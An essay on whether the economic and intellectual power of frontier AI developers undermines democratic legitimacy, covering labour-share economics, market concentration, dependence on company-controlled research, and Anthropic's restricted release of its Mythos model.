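# Economic and Intellectual Power in AI Companies and Democratic Legitimacy

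## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of them openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including research. Most adults earn their living by working, so economists and political theorists have begun to ask how the companies' success would affect democracy. Some fear that income and expertise would flow to the companies, that citizens would lose their leverage over governments, and that the companies would hold power nobody had given them the right to hold.

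In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* interviewed Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and that he had always argued for regulation. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Fortune, 2025). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had not yet passed a law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

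Cooper's question has force only if AI companies come to make decisions that people cannot avoid and that no government effectively controls. Hardly anyone thinks voters should elect the head of a car company, since a driver who dislikes one manufacturer's decisions can buy from another, and governments regulate brakes and exhaust. Amodei seems to think AI companies are heading toward that kind of power. In February 2026 he told the investor Nikhil Kamath that these companies would soon power much of the economy and that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". He added that chance had helped decide who ended up leading them (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

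### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of December 2026, frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXSI and the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges other businesses to use its models in their software. Its strongest model on sale is GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses, which supplied about 80% of its revenue at the time of the CBS interview. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Claude Code, a tool for programmers, has contributed most to its growth. Google sells access to its Gemini 4 models and runs one of them by default in the AI Mode of its search engine. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, released seven models in 2026, according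 to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). SpaceXSI sells the Grok models. Alibaba competes on price, charging $4.50 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that its Qwen4-Max model writes, compared with $40 for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the trade blog TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

These businesses have grown very fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when Cooper interviewed Amodei. A year later, on 19 November 2026, the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the end of the first day, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion. In *AI*, a comparison of the two leading companies, the commentator Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled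 up to a full year) at $81 billion and says OpenAI is heading for about $70 billion.

### Power and the right to it

Economic power is control over income, capital and services that others need. It depends more on how much others need the service than on the seller's size. Google scheduled a doubling of the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model for 1 December 2026, and OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-5 on 11 December. Both companies could do this because customers rent these models. TecAdmin lists no November release that customers can download and run themselves. But a customer unhappy with Google's price could switch to one of several rivals of similar quality, so Google had little power over that customer. It would have much more power over a hospital that had rebuilt its records, staffing and diagnosis around Google's model.

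Intellectual power is control over the most capable means of research, advice and persuasion, and over who may use them. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some of its large business customers. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale, then added safeguards that it says hinder some legitimate security research. These restrictions may well be wise, but private companies decided, by their own rules and measurements, which researchers would have which tool. A developer can also keep its best model for itself, at least for a while. Parekh describes an unreleased OpenAI model that does better than any public one on the company's internal measure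 of how well a model predicts text.

The two kinds of power need not grow together. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, puts OpenAI's losses at $5 billion and Anthropic's cash burn at $5.6 billion, when both already had models close to the best available. AI Now took the losses as a sign that the industry's power was inflated and could be broken. Revenue since then has weakened that reading without refuting it. Parekh also counts about $895 billion of commitments by Anthropic to pay for computing, which leave it vulnerable to any fall in demand.

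Democratic legitimacy is the right to make binding or unavoidable decisions for others, earned by being authorised by them and accountable to them as equals. A law is binding because people who disobey it face a penalty. A decision can also be unavoidable without binding anyone, as when the only bank in a town closes its branch. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) predicts that AI companies will make more and more of these unavoidable decisions as their models spread through finance, health care, education and public administration. It calls this a "quasi-governance" role that used to belong to public institutions.

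Legitimacy in this sense is a moral standard that a power can meet or fail regardless of what people think. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is rightful, which surveys can measure. That belief may be mistaken in either direction. People may resent a tax office that acts within its rights, or trust a company that has no right to do what it is doing. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, observe that politicians who used AI to respond better to citizens' needs might gain perceived legitimacy. Whether they also became more legitimate would depend on whether citizens could still remove them.

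The same confusion arises with popular products. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them without paying, and their use is good evidence that they find it helpful. But subscribers decide only what they themselves buy, and their choice doesn't give consent on behalf of a clerk whose employer has replaced her with the same product.

### Four conditions

Four conditions make the moral standard specific enough to apply: authorisation, accountability, political equality and the ability to contest decisions. Theories of legitimacy differ in how they rank these conditions, and few institutions fully meet all four.

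Authorisation means that the people subject to a power, or representatives they chose, granted it and set its limits. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market because an elected Congress passed statutes that let it. Drug companies must send the agency their trial protocols and results before and during testing (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Patients don't vote for the official who reads them, but the official's power traces back to an election.

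Accountability means that those who make decisions must explain them and can lose their position. A town council that lets its roads fall apart has to answer for it in public meetings, and residents can vote it out. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI will make accountability harder to establish, since after a failure nobody may know whether a person or a machine made the decision. They mention an airline that tried to hold its chatbot responsible for wrong advice it gave a customer.

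Political equality means that wealth and position give no one a larger say. Each voter in an election has one vote, while shareholders ordinarily have votes in proportion to their shares, so Anthropic's stock market listing makes its managers answerable to shareholders but not to citizens as equals. Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is generous, but they still choose where it goes.

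People can contest a decision that affects them if they can learn the reasons for it, object, and have someone independent review it. A taxpayer who thinks the tax office has made a mistake, for example, can appeal, ultimately to a court that the tax office does not control. AI Now argues that automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice have often taken this ability away, because the people affected cannot see how the systems work and sometimes do not know they exist.

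As the criminal justice example implies, a state body does not necessarily meet the conditions. Summerfield and colleagues describe EagleAI, a tool that activists in the United States use to challenge voter registrations, often on unreliable evidence. At least one county in Georgia approved it for maintaining its voter roll. An elected county government can therefore put a citizen's vote at risk through a process that the citizen may struggle to contest. A private company could in principle meet the conditions better than that county if the law gave people enough control over the company.

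### The argument in five claims

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can replace people in most paid work, including research.
2. The gains in income and expertise go mostly to a few frontier developers.
3. Citizens lose leverage, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, such as work, taxes or military service. Developers meanwhile gain influence over government.
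4. Power gained in this way fails the conditions of authorisation, accountability, political equality and contestability.
5. That power may grow unseen until it is hard to reverse.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. AI might make workers more productive without replacing them. Amodei told CBS that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but he sells the technology. Summerfield and colleagues cite studies, now a few years old, in which AI tools raised weaker workers towards the level of stronger ones. If AI does replace workers on a large scale, competition might still pass most of the gains on to customers. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth in November 2026, and Alibaba charges far less.

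Developers could also grow enormously rich while citizens keep control of the state, since a government elected by jobless voters can still tax companies and break them up. If a legislature licensed the developers, set the terms and gave people a right of appeal, even very great private power might satisfy the four conditions. The power also doesn't have to grow in secret. Anthropic's listing brought it under the disclosure rules for public companies, and it warned investors in its prospectus that AI might advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. Secrecy is more plausible for internal deployment, in which a company uses its own AI system only internally, because outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them.

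A chain of five claims is weaker than it seems on a quick read. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. But some critics do not need all five claims. AI Now holds that the industry's power is already unaccountable and says its objection stands whether or not the technology works well. Someone who shares that view can reject the prediction about jobs and still think Cooper asked the right question.

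Proponents of the argument emphasise different dangers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, that a developer could use AI internally to build up power undetected and unchecked by outsiders. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, says in an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, because existing checks and balances evolved to work at human speed. Stephanie Bell and the economist Anton Korinek focus on the danger to democracy from the inequality AI could bring. AI Now looks more at the present than the future, and at the large technology companies that supply newer developers with money and computing power.

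Much of the case about the future rests on imagined events. Stix and colleagues use hypothetical companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a career advice organisation's introduction to the problem, opens with an explicitly fictional firm called Apex AI in 2029. Such scenarios can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they give little help in judging how likely it is.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise about work because they regard AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and leave people time to adapt. Advocates of open models dispute the idea that only a few companies can have the best systems. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that concentration is dangerous and wants a research commons with enough resources to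 work at the frontier in public. In November 2025, when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out with Claude, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. If LeCun is right about the motive, some warnings about concentrated power help to concentrate it. The remedy that he and Konwinski favour depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, staying close to the best closed ones. The newest flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba are all closed.

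## How replacing workers could move income to AI developers

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to people for what they own, such as shares, buildings, machines and patents. If AI systems took over much of the work people do now, employers would spend less on wages and more on AI, and the labour share would fall. How far it fell would depend on how well AI could replace people. It is less certain that frontier developers would receive the money, because that would depend on how much they could charge.

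### A ceiling on wages

Suppose a clerk costs her employer $36 an hour and processes 60 invoices in that time. If an AI system can process invoices just as well for 12 cents each, including the subscription and the time someone spends correcting its mistakes, 60 invoices cost $7.20. The employer then has no reason to pay the clerk more than $7.20 an hour for the same work, whatever her skill or previous wage. Wherever an AI system can do the same work as well as a person, the cost of having it do what the person does in an hour sets a ceiling on the hourly wage.

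Here the ceiling is five cents below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so the clerk could not legally keep her job by matching the machine's price. She and many other clerks would have to look for other work, and with more people competing for the jobs that AI cannot do, pay in those jobs could fall too.

How much income moves to the AI company depends as much on the price as on the technology. If the computing for each invoice cost the AI company 4 cents and several companies sold equally good systems, competition would push the price down towards 4 cents. The employer would then keep most of what it used to pay the clerk, or pass the saving on to its customers. If one company had the only such system, it could charge 59 cents and employers would still have a reason to switch. The clerk would lose her job either way, but with a single seller nearly everything she used to earn would go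 to the AI company. Most of it would be economic rent, which is income above what the company needs to keep supplying the service.

A shortage of computing would protect the clerk for a while. If a drug company offered $50 for the computing that could process an hour's worth of invoices, the AI company would sell to the drug company, and it would again be cheaper to have the clerk process the invoices. Economists call this comparative advantage. People can earn a living at work that AI does better, so long as AI capacity is scarce and has more valuable uses, but each new data centre makes it less scarce.

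All of this assumes that AI does work equal to that of the people it replaces, which is hard to measure. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes one serious attempt. OpenAI's economists chose 44 occupations that account for much of American output, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 typical tasks for those occupations. The tasks took people about seven hours each. On 220 of the tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time.

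OpenAI has an interest in the results of this test because it sells the models, but a bigger problem is that the judges compared finished work produced from clear instructions. A clerk also notices when a supplier has billed twice, calls the supplier, and is responsible for any mistakes she makes. Someone still has to do that when the AI does the rest, and the ceiling on what an employer would pay for the AI should account for the cost. If checking an AI-processed invoice took as long as processing it, the employer would save nothing. Even the people Tawil calls "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, think employers will need people to check its output for now, especially in law, medicine and finance. They also point out that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so an expensive system that needs supervision could still cost less.

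### When the labour share falls

The same reasoning for a whole economy needs a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amounts of capital and labour in use. The usual choice here is the constant-elasticity function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital, and ρ describes how easily capital and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker.

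If firms compete for workers, an hour of work earns what it adds to output, which is (1 − α)(Y/L)^(1−ρ). Multiplying this wage by L and dividing by Y gives the labour share:

labour share = 1 / [1 + (α/(1 − α)) × (K/L)^ρ]

As capital per worker grows, the change in the labour share depends on the sign of ρ. When σ is above one, ρ is positive and the share falls towards zero. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the share rises. When σ is exactly one, the share stays at 1 − α.

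Suppose that α is 0.4 and that capital and labour start out equal, so workers get 60% of income. If capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, the labour share falls to 13% with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises above 99%, because machines that need operators are worth little without them, and operators are now scarce.

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, output per worker grows about 21-fold and the wage grows 4.6-fold. Workers would be far better off, but 87% of income would go to the owners of capital. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might welcome that, but someone who cares about power has more reason to worry, because the influence people can buy depends partly on how much they can spend relative to others.

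Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour disagree. Robert Chirinko's survey, *σ: The long and short of it* (2008), favoured a range of 0.4 to 0.6, which would mean that accumulating capital raises labour's share of income. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), estimated about 1.25, which would mean that it lowers that share. But both estimates describe capital such as lathes and lorries, which need people to run them, whereas an AI system that can run a lathe itself is more like an additional worker that someone owns.

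That case needs a different formula, in which AI hours add directly to human hours. Suppose AI does nine hours of work for every human hour, human and AI work together earn 60% of income, and the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between that stock and labour is one, wages fall by about 60%, because ten times as much labour shares the same buildings and machines. People do a tenth of the work and receive 6% of income, while the owners of the AI receive 54%. If investors later expand the stock of buildings and machines tenfold, wages return to their old level, but the human share stays at 6%.

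The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this reasoning to the extreme case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich reinvest the returns on what they own. The standard reply to Piketty was that as capital accumulates, returns fall and wages rise, because there are only so many workers to use it. Trammell and Patel think this was probably right about the past but argue that it will no longer hold once AI and robots can do the workers' part, because capital could then grow without needing more people. Nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and wealth would concentrate among those who started with the most and saved the most. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that capital cannot move abroad to avoid it.

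They also worried that much AI wealth sits in private companies whose shares ordinary savers cannot buy. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 opened one of those companies to anyone with a brokerage account, but few people have much to invest. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, addressed this at Yale University on 12 November in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* reports his figures from the Fed's survey of household finances. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of all household wealth, and the poorer half hold 2%. Rich households get most of their income from capital, while middle-class households live mainly on wages.

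### Work that AI cannot do

The main objection to Trammell and Patel is that production consists of many tasks, and the ones AI cannot do will become the valuable ones. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out a version of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When tasks are poor substitutes for each other, people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever machines have made cheap. In farming, for example, machines now do most of the work and food is plentiful, but agriculture is a tiny part of a rich economy.

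In a hypothetical lawsuit that costs $10,000, $8,000 pays for research and drafting and $2,000 pays for a lawyer's day in court. If AI cuts the cost of research and drafting to $100, the lawsuit costs $2,100 and the lawyer in court gets 95% of it, so the human share of spending hasn't collapsed. The AI company gets only $100, so the objection counts against the fear that developers will become very rich as well as the fear that workers will become very poor.

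But lawyers as a group earn less than before unless clients bring five times as many lawsuits or pay more for each day in court. Workers lose when a lower price doesn't raise demand much. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one employee to watch them. Sales per employee go up, and three people lose their jobs. Hand-weavers' pay and employment also fell sharply in the early nineteenth century as mechanised looms spread.

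New kinds of work might make up for this, as they have before. In 2018 about 60% of American workers had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940, according to research Tawil cites. Amodei and others who share his alarm reply that AI would soon learn the new jobs too, because it is improving within a few years at many kinds of office work at once. They say earlier machines took over particular tasks in particular industries over decades, and still needed people to load and operate them.

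The disagreement is about whether AI will remain unable to do some large class of work. The economist Anton Korinek told the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, in about 2024 that AI would probably match people at all cognitive work within a decade, with capable robots to follow within twenty years. He said people might still prefer a human carer, performer or judge, but he expected even those jobs to matter less over time. If he is right, the bottlenecks would shift from people to things like energy, land and chips, and the income would go to whoever owns those resources. The objection seems to me strong for the next several years but weak as a guarantee, because it relies on there being things AI can't do, and that list keeps getting shorter.

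### Who would collect the gains

AI developers currently spend most of the money that customers pay them. A Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Much of the spending goes to cloud providers, which rent out data centres, and through them to chip makers. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing through the end of the decade.

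The developers' shareholders have gained on paper, since investors value each company at more than a trillion dollars in expectation of later profits. If those profits don't come, the suppliers will have kept what the developers paid them, and the shareholders will have subsidized cheap AI for everyone else.

Businesses that use AI may do better than those that make it. In the interview, Korinek said that much of the economic gain would come from applying the models. Only the largest companies can afford to build a frontier model, but a small firm can rent one and often adapts faster than a large one. However, ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports Barr's concern that large businesses could keep investing in advanced systems while small ones lost market share. He thought less advanced models might still meet many of the small businesses' needs.

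Firms that use AI also compete with each other, and competition tends to pass savings on to customers. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that, across the whole American economy, innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, and nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If innovators had kept that value, profits would have risen along with productivity, but Nordhaus found that they hardly did.

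If AI one day added $30 trillion a year to output, roughly what the United States produces now, Nordhaus's 2.2% share would give developers $660 billion a year. That would make them among the richest companies in history, though it would still be a small fraction of what American workers earn. That percentage is an average over thousands of innovations, most of which rivals could copy once they understood them or once a patent ran out. A developer whose AI was hard to copy, or hard for customers to leave, could keep much more.

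Cheaper services would not compensate individual workers for their lost wages, because households benefit from lower prices in proportion to what they spend. A clerk replaced by AI might pay less for legal advice but have no salary to pay her rent.

### What could keep the gains with a few developers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Korinek and Jai Vipra, found fierce competition among the leading developers and a cost structure that could end it. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount before the first sale, while answering one more question costs little. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 to run for each million tokens. A developer that sells a billion batches of a million tokens must charge $6 per batch to break even, while a rival that sells a fifth as many must charge $26. The larger developer can charge $10, make a large profit and drive the rival out.

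Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope. One general model can serve lawyers, programmers and hospitals, so a company that has paid to develop it can enter each market cheaply. They also worry about vertical integration, in which the company that owns the model also owns the computing it runs on or the products that use it. Google already owns all three. A vertically integrated company could charge its rivals more for computing or favour its own model in its own products.

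The cost of training keeps rising, and a company that earns more can buy more chips for the next model. Better models might also speed up a developer's own research, widening its lead more than money alone could. Barr made a related point about data, computing power and the steady improvement of models, and said that the advantage of AI leaders "may prove to be unprecedented". This is uncertain because each lead must earn enough to fund the next one, and so far rivals have closed the gaps.

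Personal agents could matter more than models. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for someone online, for example by buying things, sending emails and booking tables. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that developers want agents because models have become interchangeable. He points out that a customer can replace a chatbot in minutes. An agent that has learned her preferences and can access her bank, calendar and email is much harder to give up.

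Google, Meta and Microsoft have a head start because they can put their agents into products people already use. Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android phones, Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. Von Thun says they also restrict rivals' access to those platforms and buy potential challengers. A company whose agent handled most purchases could charge sellers a commission on each one. This would be economic rent, like what the clerk's employer might pay a sole supplier, but it would come from ordinary shopping and would not require anyone to lose a job.

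Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms he describes have barely begun. He offers no figures on how often people change agents. A new agent with access to the same email and calendar could probably recover much of the information the old one had, so the lock-in depends heavily on whether companies let rivals connect to those services. He wants governments to require such connections, stop large platforms from favouring their own agents, and oblige agents to act in their users' interests rather than their owners'.

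Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, compares AI with the railways. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), he warns that a crash in the AI industry could let the dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

### What spreads the gains

Prices are falling quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* credits OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts. After Anthropic's listing, the investor Dan Niles wrote that price competition was increasing and that operating margins at the two leading companies were dropping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. He described the "commoditization" of models, meaning that buyers come to treat them as interchangeable and choose on price. In the invoice example, the price is falling toward 4 cents, and the developers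 are not keeping the clerk's wage.

Open-weight models have a similar effect, because other companies can run them and sell the service. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. A closed developer can therefore charge a high price for its newest abilities for about four months before customers have a cheaper alternative. This limits how much a developer can earn from routine work like the clerk's, which doesn't need the newest model. The limit is weaker where the newest model is worth much more than one a few months old, as may be the case in cybersecurity or drug research. It also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Open models cost money to run too, so cloud providers and chip makers would still earn income from them.

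The leading companies also keep changing places. According to Journal figures relayed by Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software companies access to many models through one account, so its customers can switch models more easily than almost anyone else. Still, a developer that had locked in its customers would not have lost so much of their spending within weeks.

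Even if two companies take turns in the lead, the gains may not be shared widely, because both could in principle charge high prices. The companies' losses suggest that they can't do so yet. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas.

If AI companies keep competing, Barr said, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, and help small businesses thrive. If a few companies win, the gains will go increasingly to their owners, according to the summary of his remarks in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He did not say which outcome he expected, but noted that vigorous competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad.

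### The industry's size and the job market today

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at the same pace. That equals about a third of 1% of annual American output, which is more than $30 trillion. This share overstates their weight in the American economy because they also sell abroad. The revenue did not become profit for their owners, since both companies spent more than they took in.

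The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts what customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected a widely repeated figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $70 billion to $50 billion. OpenAI said then that it would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. According to Freedom Bunker, it was still at about $50 billion at the end of November.

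Growth could close this gap quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Its total dates from before OpenAI's figure was corrected and may be somewhat high. If revenue tripled three more times from roughly $130 billion today, it would reach $3.5 trillion, more than a tenth of American output. But few companies of this size have ever doubled their revenue in a year, and both developers show signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

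The labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, Barr said, down from between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that he dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. The fall sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep in the past year. Barr granted that measurement problems account for part of the fall, but he saw a clear downward trend after adjusting for them. He named technological change, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power among the long-term causes.

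AI developers cannot have received much of the income that has shifted away from labour. The labour share has fallen by at least seven percentage points, each worth roughly $250 billion a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined worldwide sales equal about half a point. Firms that use AI might have gained more than the developers did, if they saved several dollars in wages for every dollar they spent on it. In that case, employment should show signs of it.

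There are some signs that AI is replacing young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They compare people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and allow for changes that affect a whole firm at once, such as a bad year. In the November 2025 version of their study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% since late 2022 relative to similar workers in less exposed ones. Older workers showed no such fall. In the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, employment in the young, exposed group was 19% below that of its peers.

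Part of the 19% relative fall can come from growth in the comparison group, and some of the young people who would have become programmers will have found other work, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these people lost their jobs to AI. The method removes the effect of a firm that cuts all its staff, but not of a firm that stops hiring junior programmers because it took on too many in 2021. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute AI's effect on the labour market.

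Barr saw "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence that AI had raised demand and created jobs. He also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He expected replacement to come fastest in tasks with clear rules and predictable results, the kind employers often give to beginners. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), a July speech, Barr had said that lower- and middle-income workers might benefit most from AI.

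The young workers in the Stanford study are a small and fairly low-paid part of the workforce, so a gap of this size moves little income from labour to capital. The shift could grow as they get older. A firm that trains no junior accountants today will have fewer senior ones in ten years, and will then either pay those seniors more or depend on AI for senior work too.

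## How expertise and research come to depend on a few companies

A firm that stops training accountants may one day have to pay an AI company for accounting expertise. Universities, banks and governments could come to depend on AI companies for research in the same way. A company with enough computing power and skilled staff can train a leading model, then choose who may use it and how much to reveal about its training. Outsiders therefore need the company's cooperation to check its claims.

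### Computing power and researchers

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of about 17 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips designed by Nvidia supply over 60% of this capacity, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. But chip designers often sell their chips, so these figures don't show how much computing power frontier developers control or how little universities have.

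Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded Databricks, estimates that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model is billions of dollars. A university laboratory that set aside $5 million a year would need 400 years to save $2 billion. The laboratory can still do good research on small models. But some training methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a professor who invents a method may never learn whether it works at scale unless a company tries it.

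AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. But according to Business Data Solutions' more recent *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary of the Stanford index, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates took academic jobs. If that is right, universities are not running out of young researchers. Still, people learn to train very large models mainly by doing it, and few places outside the companies let them. The companies also keep recruiting well-known researchers, such as Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, later led AI work at Tesla, and joined Anthropic in May 2026.

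The AI Now Institute argues that this concentration also affects which questions researchers ask. Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and computing, which the largest technology companies had. Those companies hired the specialists, and their laboratories became dominant at the main conferences. Young researchers who want a career therefore have more reason to study methods that need enormous computing than to look for ones that don't. The institute's argument is plausible, but larger models also worked better, so researchers might have chosen a similar direction without the companies' influence.

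### Training models and checking them

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it chooses by hand for performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI counts 95 on the list for 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, and companies and universities jointly made five. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made 44% of the 95. The exact numbers are provisional, since Stanford HAI's website gives 59 American models and the full chapter gives 50. A minor release also counts as much as a flagship, so the list is a better measure of who produces models than of who leads.

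Developers made 45 of the 95 models available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on computers the company controls. They released open-source training code for four of the 95 and withheld the training code for 80.

Without the code and data, an outsider can test what a model does but usually can't test the company's explanation for it. Suppose a company claims its model can't help make a virus because it removed dangerous biology from the training data. To test that explanation, an outsider would have to train the model twice, with and without the removed material, and only the company has that material and the money to do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models, how much data they used or how long training took. Epoch can still estimate the computing used in training from hardware and other clues, but outsiders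 know much less than the company does.

### Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and declined to put it on general sale. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, promised up to $100 million of free use and set a price of $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

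Anthropic's reason was that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox browser after a single pass.

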